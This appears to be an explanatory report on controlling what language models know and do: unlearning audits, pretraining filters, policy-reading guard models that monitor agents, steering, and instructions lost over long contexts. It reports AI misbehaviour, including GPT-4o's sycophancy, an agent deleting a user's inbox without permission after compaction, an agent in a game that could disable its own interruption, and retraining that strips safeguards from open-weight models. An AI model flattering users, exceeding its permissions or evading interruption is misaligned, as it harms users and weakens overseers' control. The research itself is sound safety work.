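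TOFU, a standard test of unlearning, uses 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. A model first learns about all of them and then has to forget some. Researchers use a statistical test to compare it with a model that never saw the deleted authors. A p-value above 0.05 means the test found no clear difference between the two. They also check that the model can still answer questions about the remaining invented authors, real authors and the world.

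Zhao and colleagues made a model forget 5% of the TOFU data by deleting the matching database entries. The model passed the statistical test and did no worse on other questions. NPO, one of the best methods for unlearning in weights, made the model worse at other questions, and several older methods either failed to forget or badly damaged the model. Deleting the entries required no training, and staff can undo it by restoring them.

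However, the researchers started with Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, which was already pretrained, and taught it about the invented authors using lookups. The test therefore shows that new facts can stay out of the weights, but the facts Llama learned in pretraining are still in them.

### An audit of 12,228 deletions

If a model still gives the right answer after a deletion, the answer may have come from its weights or from another database entry. The TOFU score doesn't separate these causes. In July 2026, Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, did so by asking the same question with the database in three states:

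- **FULL:** the fact is in the database and lookups are on.
- **DEL-ON:** the fact is gone but lookups are still on.
- **DEL-OFF:** the fact is gone and lookups are off.

Each deleted fact f, with right answer o, has two scores that are either 0 or 1. Parametric leakage, L(f), is 1 if the model answers o in DEL-OFF, where the answer must have come from the weights. Retrieval-mediated correctness, R(f), is 1 if the model answers o in DEL-ON but not in DEL-OFF, so it needed a lookup to recover the fact. The average of L(f) + R(f) over all the facts is the share that the model could still give after deletion.

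Take the entry (United States, Capital) → Washington, D.C. In the FULL state, the lookup finds this entry and the model answers correctly. The auditors then delete it, along with any copies under other names for the same country, relation or city. What happens next depends on the rest of the database:

| Entry that the lookup finds after the deletion | Answer in DEL-ON | Answer in DEL-OFF | L(f) | R(f) |
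|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Government of United States, Seat of Government) → Washington, D.C. | Washington, D.C. | Not Washington, D.C. | 0 | 1 |
| (United States, Largest City) → New York City | New York City | Not Washington, D.C. | 0 | 0 |

The DEL-ON answers are from the audit. The DEL-OFF answers rest on the assumption that the model behaved as it did for nearly all the other facts. In the first row, the deletion failed even though the weights did not supply the answer. In the second, the model forgot the fact but gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

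Raeesi and Roed ran 12,228 such deletions, with questions worded in six ways. They tested the 54.6-million-entry database and twelve small ones they had built about countries, politicians and sports. Some of the small databases held only the plain facts. Others stored facts under alternative names ("Alias"), added near-misses such as the largest city ("Collision"), or added other routes to the same answer ("Noise").

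| Database | Right answers before deletion | Right answers after deletion, lookups on |
|---|---|---|
| Original LMLM database | about 46% | 0.7% |
| Plain facts | about 33% | 3.7% |
| Alias | about 33% | 6.2% |
| Collision | about 46% | 7.2% |
| Noise | about 33% | 13.6% |

Parametric leakage was 0.11%, or about 13 of the 12,228 deletions. Nearly all the surviving answers came from other entries in the database. On the Noise databases, the model still gave about 40% as many correct answers after the deletions as before. That share looks smaller when measured against all the questions, because the model answered only a third of them correctly before the deletions.

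The wording of the question had a smaller effect. Averaged over the databases, the share of surviving answers ranged from 6.1% for fill-in-the-blank sentences to 9.9% for direct questions.

Two details of the setup may have affected these figures. With lookups off, the software returned "unknown" as the value, and a model trained to copy returned values may repeat that word even if it has memorised the answer. The leakage rate shows how rarely the model gave deleted facts in normal use, but the weights may hold more of them. Nobody tried to recover them through further training. Also, when no entry was similar enough to the query, the auditors' software returned the closest one anyway. A stricter system would probably have recovered fewer deleted facts, especially from the small databases of about 100 to 240 facts each.

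The audit covered only one model, with 382 million weights, but anyone who deletes a fact from any external store probably also has to find the other entries that lead to the same answer. Raeesi and Roed suggest storing each fact once, with all its alternative names pointing to that record, so that a single deletion removes the fact under every name.

### Filtering a subject out of pretraining

A database can keep individually marked facts out of the weights. To keep a model from learning about a whole subject, a developer can remove documents about it from the pretraining data. This is most useful for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Users can train such a model further to undo its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies.

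O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. A simple program first searched each pretraining document for terms from a list and kept the roughly 92% that contained fewer than two of them. A small language model then classified the rest. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document with two or more of the terms, so they also lost a lot of harmless biology.

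The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test about weapons-related biology that is not itself dangerous. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version of the test, where the model could not compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably drop.

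The filtered models also resisted retraining on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its hidden state when it processes harmful text. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Training the filtered models on these articles did not undo the filtering in this way.

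O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many, since anyone with the equipment for 100 steps could probably run more. They expect finding good training text to be the greater obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and contain only harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge.

Adding false information to the training data did not improve on filtering. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude rewrite biology documents with errors, but models trained on them often scored higher on the test. The researchers suspect that the documents, which Claude had rewritten separately, did not convey a coherent false belief. Slocum and colleagues had more success planting false facts with documents that described each fact consistently from many angles.

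Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. In other experiments, models that had seen less toxic text in pretraining were sometimes easier to push into harmful replies, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise information from a few documents to answer a technical question, but can be rude or comply with a bad request without it.

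### Finer filters in 2026

Removing a whole document because of a few sentences wastes the rest of it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed single tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while preserving knowledge of biology. For example, their filter could remove a mention of food-borne illness from an article about growing vegetables in water and keep the rest.

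They tried two ways of removing a token. One left it in the text but excluded it from the training loss, as LMLMs do with returned values. The other also replaced it with a placeholder, so that it was never part of the model's input. When both removed the same amount of medical knowledge, filtering tokens did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology than filtering documents.

Filtering had a greater effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford measured this by calculating how much computing power it would take to train an unfiltered model that predicted medical text as badly as the filtered one. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, it would take about 1/7,000 of the power used to train the filtered one when they had replaced the medical tokens, and about 1/30 when they had removed documents.

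A model can learn to refuse questions about a subject that was filtered out of its training data. After training to refuse medical questions, the model with replaced tokens refused them twice as often as an unfiltered model, and it still answered other questions. It probably only had to recognise that the subject was unfamiliar. But filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer may not be able to train them to discuss one part of a removed subject and refuse another.

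Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with unlearning during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary training steps, their method took one step of gradient ascent on medical documents that the filter had removed. A model with about 1 billion weights trained this way needed over 20 times as much retraining as one trained with filtering alone before it could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model. That retraining still used only about 0.01% as much text as pretraining. Matching an unfiltered model's predictions is a stricter test of resistance to retraining than O'Brien and colleagues' test, since a model can probably learn to predict medical prose before it can answer difficult questions about it.

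These experiments used much smaller models than today's best, and filtering may have drawbacks that they did not reveal. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studied filters that remove low-quality text and found that, with enough computing power, using no filter worked best. This suggests that large models can benefit from text that a developer might expect to be useless, though the study didn't concern dangerous subjects. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that experiments on pretraining data can be expensive, slow and prone to error. It proposes that developers share filters for material that none of them wants, such as instructions for making biological weapons.

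### Questions with the answer supplied

A filtered model can still read about the missing subject in its context. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The models answered the questions closed-book and then open-book, with the abstract in the context.

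The filtered models did well on the open-book questions. Filtering had removed the facts from their weights, but not the ability to find an answer in a passage. Models with circuit breaking did worse at using the abstracts, so the two defences complement each other. But no tested combination withstood both retraining and supplied passages.

The open-book test was easy by design, since each abstract contained the answer. It doesn't show whether a filtered model could plan an experiment or notice an error in a paper, which would take background knowledge that the filter may also have removed. A person who has the paper can also read it without a model, so the model may add little. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still treats supplied text as a reason not to rely on filtering alone, though it describes filtering as one of the most durable defences available.

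### Opening a sensitive store to trusted users

The ability to use supplied passages can also be an advantage. In a footnote, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could filter a dangerous subject out of the weights and put the information in a separate database. The model would have access to it only when working for a trusted user, such as a vaccine researcher. Everyone else would use the same weights without the database.

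Keeping restricted information in a database suits a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers. The provider's software can check who is asking before it searches the database, so restricted passages enter the context only for users allowed to see them. Other users can't get the model to reveal those passages, however they word their prompts, because the model hasn't received them. The provider can also log each search and withdraw a user's access at once. If the information were in the weights, the provider would have to rely on the model to refuse users without permission.

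The provider would still have to stop untrusted users from supplying similar documents by pasting them in or having the model search the web. It can check what enters the context, but these checks sometimes fail. It would also have to decide whom to trust, and make sure that passages in a trusted user's conversation don't end up in other users' conversations. O'Brien and colleagues did not test the proposal, so it is unclear whether a filtered model with a database would be as useful to an expert as an ordinary model.

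The developer of a downloadable model can keep the sensitive database on its own server but cannot control the rest of the context. Users can connect the model to any documents they have and train it further, and no defence in the experiments withstood both. Filtering still makes misuse harder, because users have to find the missing information themselves.

The shop can control access to less dangerous information in the same way. It can put the prices it pays suppliers in a collection that the assistant searches only for logged-in staff. If it fine-tuned the assistant on those prices instead, it would have to keep a separate model for customers or rely on the assistant not to reveal the prices.

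## Giving a model its rules at the time of use

Staff can change a fact in a database without retraining the model, and they can change a rule just as easily if the model reads it each time it makes a decision. Content moderation is a good case for comparing this with training the rules into the model, because the rules change often and each decision has a clear outcome.

### Classifiers that infer a policy and classifiers that read it

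A classifier sorts content into categories, such as reviews to keep and reviews to remove. To build one for moderation, developers usually label thousands of examples according to a written policy and train a model on the labels. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, such a classifier never receives the policy. It has to infer the rules from what the examples in each category have in common. It is fast and cheap to run, but developers have to retrain it when the policy changes.

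The two gpt-oss-safeguard models, whose weights anyone can download, instead take the policy as an input, along with the content to classify. Each writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies, then gives its conclusion. The developer decides what to do with the conclusion, and can read the reasoning, reword the policy and try again.

Suppose the shop publishes this customer review: "The shop sent me this kettle for free. It boils in two minutes and I love it." The table shows how a model should classify this review before and after the shop adds a rule.

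| | Version 1 of the policy | Version 2 of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Remove reviews by people who have not used the product. | The same rule, and: remove reviews of products that the reviewer received for free. |
| Reasoning | The reviewer describes using the kettle, so the rule does not apply. | The reviewer has used the kettle but did not pay for it, so the second rule applies. |
| Conclusion | Keep | Remove |

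With a classifier trained on labels, staff would have to find the reviews of free products among their examples, relabel them "remove" and retrain. If there were only a few such examples, the classifier might wrongly learn to remove reviews that mention free delivery. With gpt-oss-safeguard, staff add one sentence to the policy. They should still test the new policy on reviews that mention free delivery, but they can correct a mistake by rewording the sentence.

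### How well gpt-oss-safeguard applies a policy

OpenAI first developed this approach for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. The company gave the model policies and content to label, and used reinforcement learning to reward judgements that matched those of human experts. This taught the model to reach a decision from a policy's text, so it could also apply policies it had not seen in training.

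OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which each model received several policies at once. An answer counted as correct only if the model classified the content correctly under every policy.

| Model | Correct under all policies |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% |

These scores look low partly because the test is strict. A model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven policies, with independent errors, would get all seven right only 48% of the time. But a moderator who has to enforce several policies together needs the model to get all of them right.

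OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and recommends considering one for more complex risks. Giving the model a policy at the time of use is most helpful when the rules change quickly or the developer has few examples. The model's written reasoning also needs checking, because it can include statements that don't match the policy.

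Reasoning about every item is also slow and takes a lot of computation. In some launches, OpenAI spent up to 16% of total computing power on safety reasoning. To reduce this, it uses small classifiers to pick out content on subjects such as biology or self-harm, and Safety Reasoner reviews only that content. For a new product, the company often starts with a strict policy and adjusts it as it learns more about the risks, which takes less time than retraining a classifier.

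### Training a model to follow changed rules

A model may have read so many similar policies in training that it applies the usual rule instead of the one it was given. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, tried to prevent this with training examples in which a small change to the rules changes the right answer.

AdaGuard is a guard model that checks the actions of an agent, which is a model that uses tools to carry out tasks. It receives a policy and a record of the agent's actions, and lists the rules the agent broke. The same action, such as sending a document exactly as the user asked, can break one company's policy but not another's.

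The researchers made three kinds of changes to their examples:

- They changed the policy and kept the record the same, for instance by adding an exception.
- They changed the record and kept the policy the same, so that the agent refused a request it had previously carried out.
- They reordered and relabelled the rules, or added rules that nobody had broken. This kept the model from associating a label such as "rule 3" with one particular offence.

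The model first trained on 10,939 examples with the right answers and then went through reinforcement learning, which gave partial credit for incomplete lists. The score depends on the overlap between the model's list and the correct one:

F = 2 × (rules on both lists) / (rules on the model's list + rules on the correct list)

A perfect answer earns 1. A partly correct list in the right order earns −0.5 + 1.25F, apart from a small penalty for long answers. If the agent broke rules 2 and 5 but the model names only rule 2, F is 2/3 and the reward is 0.33. If the model instead names only rule 4, F is 0 and the reward is −0.5.

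The table shows how often AdaGuard and three other models correctly judged whether an agent or user had broken any rule. AdaptiveSafety is the researchers' own test, and DynaBench is an older one with different rules. DynaGuard is another guard model that reads its policy, and Jev is a commercial model built to make decisions.

| Model | AdaptiveSafety | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard-8B | 89.5% | 76.8% |
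| Jev | 82.4% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.1% | 83.1% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 64.1% | 80.1% |

AdaGuard led only on the test that resembled its training data, so some of its advantage probably comes from familiarity with that kind of example. On AdaptiveSafety, GPT-5.2 caught more violations (94% against 82%) but raised many more false alarms. AdaGuard named exactly the right rules in 77% of cases, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2. AdaGuard's accuracy was still 88% when the policy had 51 to 100 rules, so long policies were not a serious problem for it.

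### Finding the right policy in a library

A company may have dozens of policies, and a model that chooses the wrong one will give the wrong answer even if it applies that policy correctly. In *RePolicy*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model with 4 billion weights to choose policies before judging an agent's actions. The model first receives only the title and scope of each policy, such as the kind of operation it covers. It then requests the full text of the policies that seem relevant, up to five at once, and uses them to decide whether the agent acted safely.

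The researchers trained it on more than 20,000 synthetic records. They shuffled the policies, gave them new labels and added decoys, so that the model had to choose by a policy's content rather than its position. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for requesting the right policy as well as for reaching the right verdict. The share of cases in which it requested the right policy rose from 94.4% to 98.5%. However, it also requested more policies per case, about 3.2 instead of 1.9, which makes it easier to include the right one. It requested decoys less than 1% of the time.

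Jiang and colleagues then compared RePolicy with 19 other models on 7,369 records from six safety tests. The F1 score they used is high only if a model catches most unsafe cases and raises few false alarms. RePolicy averaged 88.2, and the next best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 84.2. But the general models worked from one shared safety instruction, so the comparison does not show how well Claude would use the same library. One of the six tests also contained only unsafe records, so it could not measure false alarms.

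A better way to measure the effect of the selection step is to compare RePolicy with a version trained without it. That version scored 85.8, so choosing a policy added about 2.3 points. Most of the model's ability came from the earlier training on worked examples, which alone brought it to 87.0. On one test, OpenAgentSafety, reinforcement learning lowered the score from 72.2 to 62.8.

The size of the library mattered less. As it grew from 10 policies to 50, the model requested the right one slightly less often (97.1% of the time, down from 99.4%), but its average F1 score rose from 86.1 to 87.9. Real libraries may be much larger. Jiang and colleagues also assumed that the library always contained a suitable policy, and they leave open what a model should do when policies conflict or none applies.

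### Rules that an agent writes for itself

While people write the policies that these guard models read, the agent in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) writes its own. The method, EPO-Safe, stores everything the agent learns as a short list of rules in its system prompt, without changing its weights.

One of the tests is a small grid game in which a box blocks the direct path to the goal. Pushing the box into a corner is irreversible. The agent sees a score of 45 for the direct path and 43 for a detour, but a hidden score that counts the damage gives the direct path only 35. EPO-Safe works in rounds:

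1. The agent plans its moves with the current rules in its prompt. The first rule is only to reach the target efficiently.
2. The software runs the plan and reports the visible score. It also marks each dangerous step with a warning, without explaining what was dangerous.
3. After several attempts, the agent compares those that led to warnings with those that didn't, and rewrites its rules.
4. The new rules replace the old ones in the prompt.

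After one round, the agent's rules for this game included a warning that entering the box's cell is dangerous from the north but safe from the west. Across five such games, Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically triggered no warnings by the third round. It also stopped triggering them in five written scenarios about tasks such as moving a database.

The warnings were essential. When Claude reflected on the visible score alone, it kept taking the direct path in the box game, and in a racing game it abandoned a safe route that it had followed from the start. Gallego describes the change of route as exploiting the score, but Claude's visible score also fell, from 10 to −5, so it had just switched to a worse strategy.

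False warnings did limited damage on average. When half of the harmless steps also produced a warning, the hidden score fell by 15% across the games, but it fell by 59% in a game about behaving well without a supervisor. Gallego did not test missed warnings. These are probably more harmful, because an agent can't write a rule about a danger that nobody has pointed out.

People can read and correct these rules before using them, but a rule may produce the right behavior for the wrong reason. In another game, the agent could press a button to prevent the software from interrupting it. It learned the rule that the button's cell was "a dangerous hazard", so it avoided the button. The rule contains nothing about letting people interrupt the agent, so it would not help with a different off switch.

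### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning a general assistant

The designer of a general assistant may want to set its manner or character as well as its rules. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested ways of producing 50 behaviours, including extraversion, deception, and talking like a pirate or like Marie Curie.

The simplest method was a prompt, such as "You are" followed by a description. They compared it with activation steering, which adds a fixed direction to the model's hidden state:

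new h = h + kv

The direction v is the average hidden state at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B on prompts that asked for a behaviour, minus the average on prompts that asked for the opposite or for something neutral. The number k sets the strength. GPT-4.1 scored how clearly the model's answers showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100.

| Behaviour | Prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 87.9 | 90.8 |
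| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 69.4 | 71.3 |
| Characters, such as a pirate | 88.7 | 67.1 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 89.1 | 51.4 |

Steering worked about as well as a prompt for general tendencies but much worse for behaviours that depend on specific knowledge. A steering direction can make a model more outgoing, but it does not seem to supply the details of Marie Curie's life. The shop's refund rule is also specific knowledge, so it belongs in a prompt.

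Steered answers were also less useful. Their relevance score averaged 44, compared with about 80 for prompted answers, and coherence fell from about 88 to 49. These averages include trials with very strong steering, and moderate steering would probably do less damage. Bas and Novak tested only one layer of one small model, so steering a different layer might also help.

The study lists fine-tuning as a third method but reports no scores for it. The effects of fine-tuning would last without a prompt but could spread to unrelated behaviour, as they did in the models trained on insecure code. A designer with access to the logits could also strengthen the prompt's effect during decoding.

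### Safety rules learned in training

OpenAI trains the most basic safety rules into its own assistants. In a method it calls deliberative alignment, its reasoning models learn the safety policies themselves during training and then reason about them when they answer. Training on labels alone would give the models only examples of the rules' results. Unlike gpt-oss-safeguard, these models don't need to be given the policy when they are in use.

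OpenAI reports that training its reasoning models on safety policies made them safer in several ways than earlier models that did not reason. If a developer forgets to include a safety policy in the prompt, the model has still learned one. OpenAI also uses Safety Reasoner to check the outputs of models such as GPT-5 against policies that staff can edit without more training.

A company that trains some rules into a model must also decide which of those rules an instruction can change. OpenAI explains this in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on October 29, 2026, organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

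OpenAI's Model Spec divides control among three parties, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them. Developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits that remain.

How easily an instruction can change a rule in OpenAI's Model Spec depends on the rule's level. Root-level rules come only from the Spec, and no instruction can override them. A user can override a user-level principle by explicitly asking for something else. Guidelines are weaker defaults that a user can override just by implying a different preference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the previous one and found this structure largely unchanged, though one principle, on controlling and communicating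 side effects, moved from the root level to the user level.

The shop could therefore use its system prompt to limit the assistant to questions about orders or to make it more formal. It could not use the prompt to authorise the assistant to expose customers' private information, because the root level is partly meant to prevent that.

Unlike editing a system prompt, editing the publicly available Spec does not change the behavior of a model already in use, because OpenAI still has to train the model to follow the new version. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

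### A prompt patch and a rollback in April 2025

In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o sycophantic, even though the Spec already discouraged sycophancy. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

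OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy mainly to training. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. Results on its standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy.

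OpenAI used two remedies in quick succession:

| Date | Action |
|---|---|
| April 24–25 | OpenAI releases the update. |
| April 27, late at night | It changes the system prompt to reduce the sycophancy. |
| April 28 | It starts to restore the previous version of the model, which takes about 24 hours. |

Changing the prompt was faster than restoring the old weights, and it kept the rest of the update. It reduced much of the harm, but OpenAI did not consider it enough. Restoring the old weights removed whatever in the new training was causing the sycophancy, but it also removed the intended improvements, such as fresher data and better use of memory. OpenAI could do this only because it still had an earlier version that behaved better. To keep the improvements without the sycophancy, the company would have to train the model again.

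The system prompt may also have been part of the cause. Willison (2025) compared leaked prompts from before and after the change. The earlier one told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, wrote at the time that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI's later account puts more weight on the rewards, and nobody has published a test that separates the two causes.

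Outsiders could compare the two prompts line by line within days. OpenAI called its explanation of the rewards an early assessment, even though it could examine its own training process.

### Rule-following as a trained ability

A prompt patch works only if the model follows the new prompt, and how well it follows the prompt depends on its training. The clearest evidence comes from comparing guard models with the models they were built from.

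AdaGuard started from Qwen3Guard-Gen, a guard model trained to detect a fixed set of harms. Feng and colleagues gave both models the same policies. The 8-billion-weight version of Qwen3Guard-Gen caught 26% of the violations in AdaptiveSafety and 2% of those in DynaBench. It had the rules in its context but kept classifying by the categories it had learned. After training on changing rules, AdaGuard caught 82% and 75%.

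The two gpt-oss-safeguard models improved in the same way, though by less. On the test with several policies, the larger one scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the gpt-oss model OpenAI fine-tuned to make it. The smaller one scored 43.6%, compared with 32.1% for the gpt-oss model it was made from.

This training did not make the models better at following every kind of instruction. In another test, a system message told the model not to write a certain phrase, and a user tried to trick it into doing so. The larger gpt-oss model resisted 91% of the time, but gpt-oss-safeguard resisted only 81%. OpenAI does not know why. The shop should therefore test separately whether its assistant applies the refund rule correctly to an unusual order and whether it keeps to the rule when a customer tries to talk it into an exception.

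## How long supplied context keeps its influence, and who can write to it

Suppose a customer starts a chat with the shop's assistant by writing, "Don't cancel any of my orders until I confirm." The assistant may obey in its next reply and still cancel an order an hour later. By then the context contains much more text, and the software may have replaced the start of the chat with a summary. Other people or programs may also have added instructions.

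### One response

A model given too many rules can break one in its first response. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), five models wrote short essays with 10 to 160 rules to follow, all of which a program could check. No essay with 80 or more rules followed all of them.

Language models can fail to follow even three rules at once. In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on conversations with four to ten user messages and one to three rules about format, such as how often to use a keyword. They kept only tasks that a strong model had managed at least once in eight attempts. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, followed every rule in 48.4% of conversations. With three rules, most models succeeded about a third as often as with one. Conversation length had no measurable effect, and models broke early rules no more often than recent ones.

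Those conversations were short, and much longer inputs cause errors. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), all 26 models that answered questions about both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens of documents did worse with the longer input, by a median of 10.4 percentage points.

Context length can also change what a model refuses to do. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to the tasks of AI agents. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate for harmful requests rose from about 5% to about 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 40% or less. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks halved, so its higher refusal rate doesn't mean that it became safer.

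### A long conversation

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 11 models followed rules over 50 turns, where a turn is one user message and the reply. The rules, such as "All responses must be snarky," came from real chats. The table shows how far accuracy fell between the first turn and the last.

| Rules | Average of all models | Best model (Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) |
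|---|---|---|
| One, given at the start | 26% | up to 12% |
| Three, given at the start | 38% | 25% |
| Three, added one at a time | 63% | 40% |

The last row overstates the effect of time, because the models had one rule to follow at the start and three at the end. When the user replaced a rule with a new one, accuracy returned to its original level but then fell faster than before.

The models may not have forgotten the rules they broke. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, split each conversation into two copies at the same point. In one copy the user made the next request, and in the other the user asked the model to restate the rule. When a model broke a rule in the first copy, it could still state the rule in the second 88.6% of the time. Without Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did much worse than the other six models, the share was 84.4%. Asking the assistant whether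 it remembers the customer's instruction is therefore a poor test of whether it will obey it.

Prohibitions seem to fade faster than requirements. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026), agents read a file of eight formatting rules and then worked through a long debugging task. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it always included a required incident number. Two other models showed the same pattern, but Gemma 4 31B did not. This may be because each reply with the incident number gives the model another example to copy, while a reply without bullet points contains no reminder of the ban. Gamage tested only formatting rules, so a ban on an action such as cancelling orders might last longer.

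In the same experiments, the amount of text predicted failures, but the number of turns alone did not. This may be why Xu and colleagues found no effect in short conversations.

A common explanation is that the model's attention to the rule becomes diluted, as *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. An attention head gives each token a score s and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

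weight of token i = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ), summed over all tokens j in the context so far

Suppose a rule is 50 tokens long, and an attention head scores each of these tokens 2 higher than every other token. The rule gets 27% of the head's attention when the context has 1,000 other tokens, but only 1.8% when it has 20,000. Real heads can give an important rule a much higher score, which may be why some models hardly drift. A direct question about the rule probably raises its score too, so a model can state a rule that it no longer follows.

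Repeating the rule often gets the model to follow it again. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B began to exceed a word limit but obeyed it again as soon as the user repeated it. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reports that repeating instructions at the end of a prompt often restores compliance to 90–100%. The shop's software could repeat the rule automatically every few messages.

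### A summarised conversation

Software that shortens a long conversation to a summary, a step known as compaction, can remove an instruction altogether.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent built with OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until told to. The same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost the instruction, according to a post that Willison (2026) quotes. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the agent deleted the inbox and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it.

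Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation 100 times with an agent that used gpt-oss-120b. The agent deleted no emails before compaction, but in 30 sessions it deleted some afterwards without permission. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction helped, but the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In a broader test with several summarisers, the summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average.

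In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) found that the loss depends on where the rule is and whether training also supports it. Seven models never broke a rule while the full text was in their context, but broke one in 30% of cases after compaction. The violation rate rose by 50 percentage points for rules particular to one organisation, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, but by only 6 points for general norms, such as not revealing someone's social security number, because the models had often learned in training to refuse such requests.

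Chen also put the same organisational rules in different parts of the context and tested three models.

| Where the rule was | Rise in violations after compaction |
|---|---|
| System message | 0 points |
| User's message | 50 points |
| Saved memory | 45 points |
| Tool result | 33 points |

The system message was safe because the software kept it unchanged and summarised only the rest.

Stronger models lose rules too. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. Each summary drew on the one before, so the average number of missing rules rose from about one in the first summary to about two in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7, although they were instructed to keep such constraints when summarizing.

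The researchers also examined 44 real coding sessions. The summaries dropped 6% of users' descriptions of what to build, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can work out from its own files what it is building, but those files usually don't contain the user's restrictions.

A simple remedy is to keep rules out of the summary. Wang and colleagues used a separate program to collect standing instructions and add them back after compaction, which preserved over 90% of them. Chen put the rule back in full after each compaction, and the violation rate returned to 0%.

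The shop's refund rule is safe if the software sends the system prompt unchanged every time. The customer's request not to cancel anything is in the conversation, so the software needs to record it separately. Better still, the ordering system could block any cancellation that the customer hasn't confirmed, whatever the model does.

### Saved memory

A new session normally starts without the old conversation. To carry information over, many assistants and agents save text and load it again later.

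ChatGPT had two forms of memory in April 2025, according to reader comments on Seth Herd's essay *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025). One was a list of facts that the model wrote and the user could edit, clear or turn off. The other seemed to search past conversations and add a written summary of the user. The writer Gwern inferred this from users' reports that the model either recalled something from an earlier conversation or didn't, since fine-tuning the model on each user's chats would probably have made its recall vaguer.

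Agents also save records of their work, including methods that succeeded or failed, and search these records when they get a similar task.

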